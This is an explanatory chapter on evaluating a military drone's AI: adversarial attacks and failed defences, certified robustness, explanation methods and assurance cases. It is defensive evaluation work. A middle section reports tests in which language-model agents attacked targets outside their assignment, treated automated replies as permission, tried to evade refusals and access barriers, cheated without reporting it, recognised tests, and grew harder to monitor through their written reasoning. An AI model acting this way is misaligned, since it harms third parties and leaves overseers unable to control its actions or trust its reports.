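The claim made for the drone assumes that an opponent doesn't have the model's weights, but keeping them secret gives limited protection. The opponent can train a similar model and alter pictures to fool it, and those pictures may also fool the original. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017) copied a commercial image classifier by querying it, and the commercial classifier then mislabelled 84% of their altered pictures. An evaluator should test the drone's model both this way and with the real weights, since an opponent could recover them from a lost drone.

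To test printed patterns, the evaluator has to search for a design that works from many angles and distances and in different light, then print and photograph it. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, made a 3D-printed turtle that a standard classifier labelled as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and as a turtle in only two. A certifier should ask for such photographs taken with the system's own camera, because some attacks that work on a file fail after printing, and a patch that fails at one height may work at another.

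### A history of broken defences

A successful attack proves that a model has a weakness. Developers have often mistaken a failed attack for evidence of a strong defence, when a different attack might have succeeded.

In 2016, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues published *defensive distillation*, which trains a second network on the output scores of the first. On one of their networks, it cut an attack's success rate from 95% to below 0.5%. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2017), Carlini and Wagner changed the attack and succeeded every time. Distillation had made the gradient too small for the old attack to use, but images that could fool the network still existed.

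The same mistake turned out to be common. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven relied on hiding or scrambling the gradient. The team broke six of these completely and one partly, by replacing the obstructive step with a smooth approximation or averaging over its randomness. Two years later, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 13 more defences, although most of the developers had tried to tailor their test attacks to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 defences meant to protect language models from malicious instructions. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although most of the developers had reported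 attack success rates near zero.

Defence guidance has been slow to reflect this knowledge. In 2025, the TAID Working Group still listed distillation and hidden gradients among the available defences, though it warned that no single defence works against every attack and that defences can make a model less accurate or slower.

Passing an attack test may be weak evidence that a model is robust. In an invented example, one defended model in three is robust and always passes. If weak models pass a standard attack 80% of the time, a model that passes has only a 38% chance of being robust. If testers adapt the attack to the defence and weak models pass only 10% of the time, that chance rises to 83%. The value of a pass therefore depends heavily on how often weak models fail the test.

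A certifier should ask who designed the attack, how long they worked on it and whether they knew how the defence works. Simple checks can also reveal a faulty attack. An attack that may change the pixels without limit should succeed on every picture, and if it doesn't, something is wrong with it. An attack without access to the model's weights should not do better than one with access.

The defence that has held up best is *adversarial training*, which adds attacked pictures to the training data. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached about 74% accuracy on a benchmark of very small pictures, under a standard set of attacks with a limit of 8 levels. This was the best result at the time, but the model still got about a quarter of the pictures wrong.

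### Certified robustness from random noise

*Certified robustness* avoids the guessing about attacks. It is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated size alters the model's label for a given picture. (It has nothing to do with a certificate from an authority.) *Randomised smoothing*, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) developed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, obtains such a guarantee in four steps:

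1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
2. Have the model label each copy, and use the most common label as the output.
3. From the counts, calculate a cautious lower limit p on the probability of that label.
4. Calculate the guaranteed radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a fraction p of a standard normal distribution lies. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. The radius R is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

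The guarantee works because a small change to the picture shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so it still overlaps heavily with the old one. If an attacker changes the picture by a distance d, the label's probability can fall no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). For d = 0.3, this lower bound is 75%, down from 90% with no change. The bound reaches 50%, where another label could win, at d = R. The argument does not depend on the network's internal workings, so it applies to very large models.

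The number of copies limits the radius. Even if 1,000 copies all get the same label, an evaluator who wants 99.9% confidence can only claim p = 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. With 100,000 copies the radius grows to 1.9. An accelerator that labels 1,000 pictures a second would need 100 seconds to label that many copies, so the drone could not calculate a certificate for each picture in flight. The certificate also applies only to the smoothed model, which takes the majority vote over noisy copies. It does not cover a drone that labels each picture once without noise.

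More noise enlarges the radius within which the label is guaranteed, but it also hides small vehicles. On a standard set of photographs with 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed a correct label within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of the pictures.

### Certified robustness from bounds

*Bound-based verification* starts with the allowed range of each pixel value and calculates, layer by layer, the range of every number in the network. If the lowest possible score for "bus" is above the highest possible score for every other class, no change within the allowed pixel ranges can alter the label.

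A tiny network shows the difficulty. It has two inputs, a and b, each between 0.4 and 0.6. One neuron computes a − b and another b − a, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. Each output lies between 0 and 0.2, and only one can be above zero at a time, so their sum is at most 0.2. Simple bounds treat the outputs as independent and allow a sum of up to 0.4, so a verifier using them could not prove that the sum stays below 0.3. It can prove this by treating the cases a ≥ b and a < b separately. Every such split can double the work, so 50 undecided neurons could produce about 10¹⁵ cases. Modern tools use tighter bounds to avoid most of the splits.

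Developers compare their verification tools every year at the VNN-COMP competition. In 2025, eight teams took part, and α,β-CROWN won for the fifth year running. The competition's networks have ranged from an aircraft collision-avoidance controller with about 13,000 weights to an image classifier with 138 million. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, because some of the questions about the large classifier allow only one pixel to change. The scores can also mislead, because they are relative to the best tool's score on each set of problems. The best tool on a set gets 100% even if it leaves many problems unsolved. A certifier should ask how many properties the tool proved, refuted and left undecided when time ran out.

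Results on the benchmark of very small images give a better idea of the solve rate. In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2024) trained networks to be easy to verify.

| Permitted change per pixel value | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct and proven robust |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 255 levels | About 80% | About 63% |
| 8 of 255 levels | About 53% | About 35% |

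Under the larger limit, the model is wrong on almost half of the unaltered pictures, which is too many for military use even with a proof. Bound-based verification seems more useful for small networks with few inputs, such as one that steers the drone. The proof also has to cover the converted weights on the accelerator and their rounding, because a proof for one network may not hold for a slightly different one.

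### Patches and changes of meaning

Both methods normally guarantee resistance to small changes spread over the picture, but a printed patch makes large changes in one place. If a patch covers 10 by 10 pixels and changes each of their 300 colour values by 0.5, the Euclidean distance is √(300 × 0.25), or about 8.7, which is more than 13 times the radius of 0.64.

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) is one method designed for patch attacks. It covers parts of the picture in turn and compares the resulting labels. It guaranteed a correct label for 62% of pictures against any single square patch occupying 2% of the picture's area. The guarantee does not extend to two patches or a larger one.

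A certificate guarantees that the model's label stays the same within the radius, even if the correct label changes. Suppose a distant vehicle has a gun barrel that covers 10 pixels and differs from the background by only 0.1 in each colour value. Removing the barrel changes the picture by about 0.55, which is within the radius. If the model has a certified "bus" label for the picture without the barrel, it must also answer "bus" when the barrel is present.

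Measures of distance between pictures also cannot describe a turned vehicle, a new type of troop carrier or a bus full of soldiers. The claim about the drone and disguised buses therefore still needs a field trial in which a skilled team chooses the disguises. If the model mislabels none of 299 disguised buses, the evaluator can say that it withstood this team's disguises. The usual upper limit of 1% on the error rate would follow only if enemies picked disguises at random from the same collection.

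### Standards and programmes

ISO/IEC 24029 is the main international standard on the robustness of neural networks. According to Mavroyiannos and colleagues, Part 1 gives background on existing methods, and Part 2, from 2023, explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods that prove robustness. Neither part sets a threshold that a drone must meet to pass, but GuardAI still chose both for detailed study from 886 standards and drafts, which suggests that a certifier will find little that is more specific.

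ETSI's TR 104 066 covers the security testing of machine-learning components, including how to decide whether a test has passed and when to stop testing. It doesn't cover integrating a component with the rest of a system, so a laboratory could follow it without ever testing a drone's camera and model together. A European standard on evaluating computer vision, with requirements for metrics and test resources, was still being drafted in early 2026, with a vote forecast for September.

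NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, updated in 2025, classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, and by the stage of the model's life cycle they target. It would help an evaluator write the drone's attacker clause precisely and spot attacks the clause omits, but it doesn't prescribe tests.

DARPA's GARD programme, which ran until 2024, produced software for attacking and defending models and a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places. Its SABER programme, which followed in 2025, aims to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to attack AI-enabled ground and air systems under operational conditions. SABER is closer to what a certifier needs because a red team can combine a patch with jamming or a cyber attack, but its results will probably be secret.

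### Whether an agent stays within its assignment

An *agent* based on a language model plans its own steps and uses tools such as a web browser. If the army uses one to look for flaws in the drone's software, the evaluator has to test both what the agent can do and whether it attacks systems outside its assignment.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network and asked models to take control of part of it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A configuration error had given the models better access than AISI intended, and the network had no human defenders. The result shows that the newer models could do serious damage if they left their assignment, but the test did not measure how often they would leave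 it.

A *supply-chain attack* plants malicious code in software that others rely on. AISI separately tested whether models would carry out such an attack against simulated targets outside the permitted scope, and published the results on 28 September 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, while GPT-5.5 never did. The newer model did better in OpenAI's own tests, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

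| Behaviour | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round an automatic reviewer's refusal | OpenAI | 5% | None |
| Looked for a way past a warning or access barrier | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked planted targets outside a very hard task | OpenAI | 55.4% | None |
| Completed a supply-chain attack outside the scope | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The results don't necessarily conflict. AISI's figure counts completed attacks, so it depends on skill as well as willingness, and a less capable model may have tried and failed. That probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because AISI also found a higher rate of unsanctioned attack activity in general, including fake identities that deceived developers. The situations also differed. OpenAI planted only two targets in its test and acknowledges that a zero there does not show that the model would respect every boundary.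 A good result in one kind of situation therefore gives a certifier little evidence about another.

Unclear instructions explain part of AISI's result. When AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An army that leaves an agent to work overnight could create the same situation, so the test should include unanswered and ambiguous requests.

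AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, which is a fair reason not to use the 29.2% as a forecast. OpenAI made a similar point about earlier incidents in which its models reached the public internet during outside tests, including AISI's. It said the safeguards had been reduced and the conditions did not reflect ordinary deployment. But a certifier also needs to know what happens if the safeguards fail, and should ask for results with and without them.

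Applying the earlier bus calculation here shows how expensive a strong claim would be. The published percentages would fit 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs. If GPT-5.5 also had 48 runs, all without an attack, the upper limit on its rate would still be about 6%. To support a rate below 0.1%, the evaluator would need 2,995 runs without an attack. If each took as long and cost as much as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the simulated company network (15.4 hours and $168), the total would be more than five years of running time and about $500,000. Laboratories can do the runs in parallel, but someone also has to check what the agent did.

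### Models that recognise a test

The drone's model cannot usefully distinguish a test picture from a real one, but a language model may identify a test from invented company names or a network with no other users. AISI calls this *simulation awareness* and considers it the main limitation of its September results, which it could distort in either direction. A model may behave better if it infers that someone may be watching, or attack more freely if it infers that the targets are not real.

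Agents can be good at finding such clues. In April 2026, AISI reported that an open-source agent in one of its closed test environments had identified the institute by name and one of the human operators, despite countermeasures. Evaluators can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but this only catches suspicions that the model writes down.

Testers can also make the test harder for a model to recognise. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test environment whose records none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from those of real use. That makes a clean result more credible, although the study lists test recognition and the limited range of scenarios among its limitations. For an army, the best material would be records of its own AI agents' past work, which a laboratory could replay after adding an opportunity to stray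 from the assigned task.

A model may also pass by exploiting the test. Every model that AISI examined for cheating tried to complete tasks by unintended or unauthorised means. The models did not reliably report this when asked, and their reasoning often showed no trace of it. An evaluator therefore has to check how an agent reached its result, using records that the agent cannot alter.

A laboratory that connects an agent to the internet to make a test realistic may cause the harm it is trying to measure. In the summer of 2026, AISI discovered that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A sealed simulation, however, gives the model more evidence that it is being tested.

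## Judging explanations as evidence

A test on 2,995 buses shows how often the drone's model mislabels a bus, but not whether it recognised the others by their shape or by the asphalt under them. An explanation is supposed to supply that reason. A certifier should treat it like any other measurement and check how reliable the method that produced it is.

### Who needs an explanation, and for what

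The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says the detail and timing of an explanation should suit its audience. It distinguishes *operational explainability*, for the person using the system, from *development and post-operations explainability*, for engineers, certifiers and investigators, who need far more detail. EASA does not regulate military aircraft, but an army can use the same distinction.

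| Who asks | Question about the drone | Useful evidence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Why does the model confuse these buses with armoured vehicles? | Heat maps, lists of errors, inspection of the network | Weeks |
| Certifier | Does the model depend on something that will be missing in the field? | Explanations that have passed tests of their own | Weeks |
| Operator | Should I rely on this label? | A confidence score, a warning about unsuitable conditions | Seconds |
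| Investigator | Which picture produced the wrong label, and what was on the screen? | Recordings and the exact model file | Months |

These distinctions come from Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on AI, published in March 2024. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 on 3 June and took comments on it until 12 August. The proposal extends the guidance to advanced automation and more AI techniques. According to the independent essay *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the proposal keeps the split between the two kinds of explainability. Neither issue is binding. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act.

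Issue 02 asks the supplier to list everyone besides the operator who needs explanations, state what each needs, and name the methods that will meet the need. The system must indicate its confidence in each output and monitor whether its inputs lie within the operational design domain. It must also provide the means to record the information investigators will need. Recording should start automatically no later than the system does and continue for as long as the system runs.

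For the drone, this means saving the exact pixels the model received. Flaherty, in *Getting to trust AI*, notes that a model with fixed weights always produces the same output from the same input, so an investigator can repeat the decision later and apply any explanation method. The compressed video from the operator's screen would be unsuitable, because compression alters the pixels. Uncompressed colour pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, saved at 25 a second, take up about 1.1 gigabytes an hour for each vehicle. The army should encrypt this record, since an opponent may recover the drone.

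ISO/IEC TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models*, a technical specification published in September 2025, provides international terminology. Its March 2025 draft distinguishes a *rationale*, which identifies what actually affected the system's decision, from a *justification*, which is information sufficient for choosing that decision, whether or not the system used it. For example, "It has tracks and a turret" justifies the label "armoured vehicle", but the model may have responded to mud in the image. The draft counts both as explanations, so a certifier has to ask which one a supplier is offering.

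### One picture, five techniques

Suppose a bus stands on a muddy track and the drone's model labels it an armoured vehicle with a score of 0.9.

A *heat map* colours the parts of the picture that matter most to the score. The simplest kind uses the gradient for each pixel. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in 2017, works on the grids of numbers, called feature maps, that a late layer of the network produces:

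heat map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Here Aₖ is the k-th feature map, and αₖ is the average gradient of the class's raw score with respect to the values in that map. If the feature maps are 8 by 8 and the picture is 64 by 64, each cell covers 64 pixels. The heat map could highlight the track but not pick out a gun barrel ten pixels in size.

*Feature attribution* gives each part of the input a number. One method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and which Lundberg and Lee applied to model explanations in 2017. An evaluator hides parts of the picture and records the score for "armoured vehicle":

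| Visible | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither vehicle nor track | 0.1 |
| Vehicle only | 0.3 |
| Track only | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Adding the vehicle raises the score by 0.2 without the track and by 0.4 with it, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.3. The track's value is 0.5, and the two values add up to the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9. With 20 regions there are about a million combinations, so practical tools test only a sample. The result also depends on whether the evaluator hides a region with grey, blur or a piece of another picture.

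A *counterfactual* is a small change to the input that would have produced a different label. If replacing the mud with asphalt changes the label to "bus", an operator can understand the problem at once. The search must consider only plausible changes, because the smallest change in pixel values is usually an adversarial example, which looks like noise and doesn't help a person understand the label.

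*Concept-based methods* test how an idea that people choose in advance affects a network's output, so they can't reveal a shortcut that nobody thought to test. In the method that Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues published in 2018, an evaluator collects pictures of muddy tracks and random pictures, and records the numbers inside the network for both. A simple classifier finds the direction that separates the two groups. The evaluator then counts the pictures of armoured vehicles for which a small step in that direction raises the score. As a control, the evaluator repeats the procedure with random pictures in place of the muddy tracks.

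*Inspection of internal representations* examines the network itself. An evaluator might find that the pictures that most strongly activate one unit all contain mud. This shows only a correlation. If switching the unit off changes the label, that is better evidence that the model uses the unit.

EASA lists several of these techniques for image classifiers, including heat maps and searches for inputs that cause strong activations, but it calls the list illustrative and expects research to change it.

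### Testing the explanation

In 2018, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues published *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which tested several kinds of heat map on networks whose weights they had replaced with random values, layer by layer. A network with random weights cannot recognise vehicles, so its heat map should differ from the trained network's. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided backpropagation is a popular method that produces sharp heat maps, but these barely changed when the team randomised the later layers. The method was largely tracing edges in the input image, which is why its maps looked so convincing.

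In 2023, Binder, Weber and colleagues showed two flaws in this check. The usual ways of comparing the maps give noisy methods better scores, and randomising from the output end leaves much of the network's earlier processing intact. A certifier can still reject a method whose map stays the same when all the weights are random, but a method that passes has met only a minimal requirement.

The next check is to remove the highlighted region. In the example, hiding the track lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.3. Hiding an equally large patch of field should barely change the score. If it lowers the score as much, the model may be reacting to an unfamiliar grey patch. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in 2019 by removing the highlighted pixels from the whole dataset and retraining the network. Several common explanation methods were no better than random selection at finding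 important pixels. However, the retrained network is a different model, so this procedure is better for comparing methods than for certifying one drone.

Krishna, Han and colleagues reported in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) that explanation methods often disagree and that practitioners had no principled way to choose between them. A supplier could therefore try several methods and submit the most reassuring explanation. Agreement between methods is only modest support for an explanation, because methods built on the same gradient can share the same fault.

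Explanations can also be manipulated. In 2019, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues made slight changes to pictures that hardly affected the network's output but made the heat map spell out a sentence saying that the explanation had been manipulated. A year later, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues attacked explanation methods that work by altering inputs. Their classifier made racially biased decisions on real data but detected the altered inputs and gave unbiased answers to those, so the tools reported harmless reasons for its decisions. An evaluator should run the explanation software independently, on the same file that will be installed on the drone.

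The most useful way to test explanations is on a model where the correct answer is already known. In 2022, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained models to depend on planted shortcuts and tested whether explanations would reveal the shortcuts to someone who did not know what to look for. The explanations generally did not, particularly when the shortcut was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some methods also indicated shortcuts that the model did not use. Work by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues in 2024 suggests that better software won't entirely solve this problem. They proved that for sufficiently flexible models, widely used attribution methods, including Shapley values, can do no better than guessing on some basic questions about how a model will respond to a changed input.

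A laboratory could apply the same idea to the drone by training ten reference models and tossing a coin for each to decide whether all the armoured vehicles in its training data stand on mud. An evaluator would then sort the models using only their explanations. Someone guessing would sort all ten correctly about once in a thousand attempts.

### What explanations do to the people who read them

In an encouraging early experiment in 2016, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a poor classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 students with some training in machine learning, and ten of the students trusted the model. After they saw which parts of the pictures it used, only three did. But the students had time to think and were looking for a fault that a picture made obvious.

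In the same year, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues studied a task closer to an operator's. Thirty participants managed several unmanned vehicles in simulated military missions, while software recommended one plan and a backup. As the display added the software's reasons, and then its predictions and uncertainty, participants more often accepted good recommendations and rejected bad ones. They took no longer and reported no greater workload. The reasons concerned factors such as speed and coverage, which participants could check against the mission's goals.

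Heat maps had much less effect in a larger medical experiment. In 2023, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose the cause of acute respiratory failure from written cases with chest X-rays. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a model deliberately biased, for example, to associate old age with pneumonia.

| Help given | Accuracy compared with 73.0% unaided |
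|---|---|
| Good model | +2.9 points |
| Good model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps recovered about two of the eleven points lost, a difference that chance could explain. The clinicians were answering an online survey, not treating patients, but they were experts in the task, so drone operators under fire would probably do no better with a heat map.

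Overall accuracy in a study can also rise when explanations make operators trust the model too much. Suppose operators review 1,000 labels, 100 of them wrong. Without explanations, they accept 60 wrong labels and reject 90 right ones. With explanations, they accept 80 wrong labels but reject only 18 right ones. Their accuracy rises from 85% to about 90%, even though they catch half as many of the model's errors. If those errors include buses labelled as armoured vehicles, the army is worse off. In 2021, Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer on text tasks, whether or not it was right. A trial should therefore report accepted wrong labels and rejected right ones separately.

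### Written reasoning from language models

Many language models write out steps, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. The chain of thought from the agent that searches the drone's software for flaws may be a justification rather than a rationale, even though it looks like the ideal explanation.

Researchers test this by changing something that should not affect the answer. In 2023, Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models example questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. Chen, Benton and colleagues ran a similar test on newer reasoning models in 2025. They added hints to questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

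A model's written reasoning can help catch misconduct even if it leaves out some causes of the model's behaviour. *Monitorability* is how well a reader, often another model, can detect bad behaviour from that text. In 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor reading a model's reasoning caught far more cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only the model's actions. When they trained the model to avoid suspicious reasoning, it often continued to cheat but stopped writing about it.

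OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models", according to Gizmodo. In one evaluation, telling the model about a monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. The Stack quotes Tomek Korbak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, as saying that chain-of-thought monitoring is a core part of the company's safety strategy and "has no good substitute now".

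OpenAI concedes that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, though the evidence comes largely from tests that instructed the model to do so. OpenAI has seen no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text, and infers that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Astra respected restrictions better than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own tests, but it is harder to monitor, so a certifier is less able to confirm that good behaviour. Clean reasoning is only weak evidence of good behaviour, though suspicious reasoning is a strong reason to investigate.

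### Explanations or measured performance

Flaherty describes a trial that is a good argument for requiring explanations. An autonomous Royal Navy vessel was crossing an empty Solent at speed on a clear day when it suddenly stopped. A helicopter then flew past its bow at 100 knots, about 30 metres up. The vessel had apparently treated the helicopter as a surface craft, for which giving way was probably correct. A test that scored only collisions would have recorded a success. Somebody who knows why the vessel stopped can foresee other cases, such as an emergency stop with another ship close behind. NATO's principles for responsible AI include explainability and traceability.

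In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued against requiring explanations in medicine. Doctors have long prescribed drugs whose mechanism nobody understood, because trials showed that they worked. On this view, requiring explanations may exclude the more accurate system and lead to deaths, while a plausible explanation can make a bad system seem credible. The ISO/IEC annex on limitations reflects part of this concern, since it covers over-interpretation and "excessive persuasion". Even EASA treats evidence of performance as a prerequisite for explainability, which it considers impractical otherwise.

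Measured performance should decide whether the drone's model meets its claim, because the available explanations are too unreliable to outweigh a failed test or replace a missing one. Explanations are most valuable for choosing the next test. If a heat map suggests the model relies on mud, the evaluator can photograph 299 buses on muddy tracks. If the model labels all of them correctly, its error rate in those conditions is below 1% with 95% confidence, whatever the heat map showed. Testing works less well when nobody can sample the conditions, as with an enemy's future disguises. The army should then limit what depends on the model's label. EASA similarly plans to bar machine learning, at least initially, from aircraft functions at the two highest levels of criticality.

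EASA's guidance sets no pass mark for an explanation. A certifier can nevertheless put these demands in a contract today:

- a statement of who will use each explanation, for which decision and in how much time
- results of the randomisation, removal and known-answer tests, on the converted model file
- access for the laboratory to run methods of its own choosing
- confidence scores checked against actual error rates, and a warning when conditions fall outside the operational design domain
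- recordings that let an investigator repeat a decision
- a trial with real operators, under time pressure and with some wrong labels, before any explanation appears on their screens
- for agents, logs of every action that the agent cannot alter, kept separately from its written reasoning

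## Deciding on the evidence and keeping the certificate valid

A certifier who has provenance records, leakage measurements, attack tests and explanations must still decide whether together they justify using the drone. An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. NCC Group (2026) cites the international definition, under which the argument links evidence and assumptions to a claim. If an assumption fails, a test result may no longer support the claim.

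### An assurance case for the drone

The top claim might read:

> Within its operational design domain, the drone's model is accurate and secure enough to suggest labels to an operator, who checks each label before anyone acts on it.

Six sub-claims support it.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The drone runs the file the laboratory tested | Signed records, signature check at start-up | Nobody has stolen the supplier's signing key |
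| 2. It labels fewer than one bus in 1,000 as an armoured vehicle | Field test on 2,995 buses without an error | The army will see similar buses in similar conditions |
| 3. It finds nine in ten armoured vehicles | Field test | The enemy uses the vehicle types in the test |
| 4. It mislabels fewer than one disguised bus in 100 | Field test on 299 disguised buses, gradient attacks | The enemy's disguises resemble the test team's, and the enemy lacks the weights |
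| 5. It withholds labels in unsuitable conditions | Flights at dusk and in fog | The light and visibility sensors work |
| 6. Operators catch nine in ten wrong labels | Trial under time pressure | Operators in the field are no more tired or rushed |

The top claim depends on all six supporting claims. If an assessor is 95% sure of each, the doubts can add up to 30%, so the assessor may be only 70% sure of the top claim.

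Sub-claim 4 is the weakest. Suppose the fleet encounters 20,000 ordinary buses a year and 500 that an enemy has disguised to provoke an attack on civilians. At the claimed limits, the model mislabels up to 20 ordinary and five disguised buses, and two or three of these get past the operators. If the enemy finds a better disguise that works on one bus in five, the model mislabels 100 disguised buses and ten get past the operators. The true number would probably be higher, because a good disguise also fools people. More tests on ordinary buses would hardly change that number. The army would gain more by requiring a second source, such as radar or a ground patrol, before anyone acts on an "armoured vehicle" label.

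### Who accepts the remaining risk

Accepting the remaining risk is part of accreditation, so it falls to an official with authority over the operation, not to the laboratory. The evaluator should be independent of both the supplier and the unit that wants the drone by spring.

Independent reviewers can also find faults in the argument itself. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of a safety case in which Google's AI laboratory argued that its model was unable to scheme (pursue hidden goals). Two reviewers each examined every step in one branch of the argument, then criticised each other's work. They found an incomplete top claim, poorly defined terms and unresolved *defeaters*, which are specific reasons to doubt a step. Some of the faults were less important departures from the reviewers' preferred format, but an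 undefined term in a claim is serious, and further testing of the model would not have revealed it.

### The British route

The British directive introduced earlier, JSP 936, is based on five principles. Project teams must consider the effects on people, make named humans responsible, ensure that those involved understand the system, reduce bias and harm, and show that the system is reliable. Each use of AI also receives an ethical risk rating, which determines who must approve that use.

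| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second most senior civil servant or, exceptionally, ministers |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the investment approvals committee |
| Moderate or minor | The service or other top-level organisation, which may delegate the decision |

AI used to apply force receives special attention, as do novel or contentious uses. The rating depends on *residual risk*, the risk that remains if all the controls work as intended. For the drone, the rating would assume that operators check the labels, so an approving official should also ask what it would be if they did not.

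Suppliers must demonstrate that they have the people, processes and experience to deliver a product that merits the confidence required. They must document where all training and test data came from and argue convincingly that third-party software does not undermine the result. The UK Ministry of Defence deliberately sets no scale of dependability and asks only that confidence match the reliance placed on the system. This suits a directive that covers both personnel software and weapons, but it does not tell a supplier how much testing is required.

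Each service or other defence organisation appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer and sends the ministry an annual statement of ethical assurance. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) makes clear that these officers do not develop, test or certify systems. It describes the implementation of responsible AI as at a "formative stage", with gaps in skills and data management. The directive's cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools do not exist yet.

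Cockburn and Farrow examined the requirements of the JSP 936 directive in *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (June 2026) and found eight areas of difficulty. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, an automated summary, these include managing evidence, the interaction between people and AI, and ethics. Cockburn and Farrow also question what counts as adequate evidence and argument. They consider the directive a sound foundation that needs better methods, guidance and skills. Because they interpreted the directive's text, they can identify where projects are likely to struggle but not how often they do.

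### What the AI Model Arena can show

The UK Ministry of Defence's AI Model Arena compares suppliers' models on military tasks. According to the ministry's *Launching the AI Model Arena*, it can assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security. The ministry's Defence AI Centre developed it with the British company Advai and a government investment fund. Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* confirms that it went live in March 2026.

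The Arena screens models before fuller testing, and a buyer should not use a winning score as evidence for a claim. Suppose 100 models all have a true accuracy of 90%, and each labels 500 pictures. If their errors are unrelated, the best score will typically be about 93% by luck, so the winner needs a fresh test. The ministry also predicts in its announcement that the approach will ultimately deliver "the same insight as more intensive review techniques", but it gives no evidence for this and says that more comprehensive testing will follow.

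*Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the Arena as a working pilot without permanent status. It also finds no defined way to use Arena results in monitoring systems in service. If there were one, the drone's Arena scores could be the baseline for detecting later deterioration.

### The American route

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, reissued in January 2023, requires senior officials to review most weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, once before formal development and again before fielding. After a change, testers must check that the weapon's critical safety features still work. An unarmed surveillance drone would probably fall outside the directive unless a weapon used its labels. DoDM 5000.101, a manual from December 2024, covers operational and live-fire testing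 of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The department can amend either document without Congress, so a supplier should confirm the current edition before planning tests.

The defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, gives the department further duties. Section 1512 calls for a department-wide policy on AI security, and section 1513 calls for security requirements that can go into contracts. Section 1533 creates a team to assess AI models and gives it until June 2027 to develop a common framework. These sections are in force, but they instruct the department and do not themselves set a test that a drone maker must pass.

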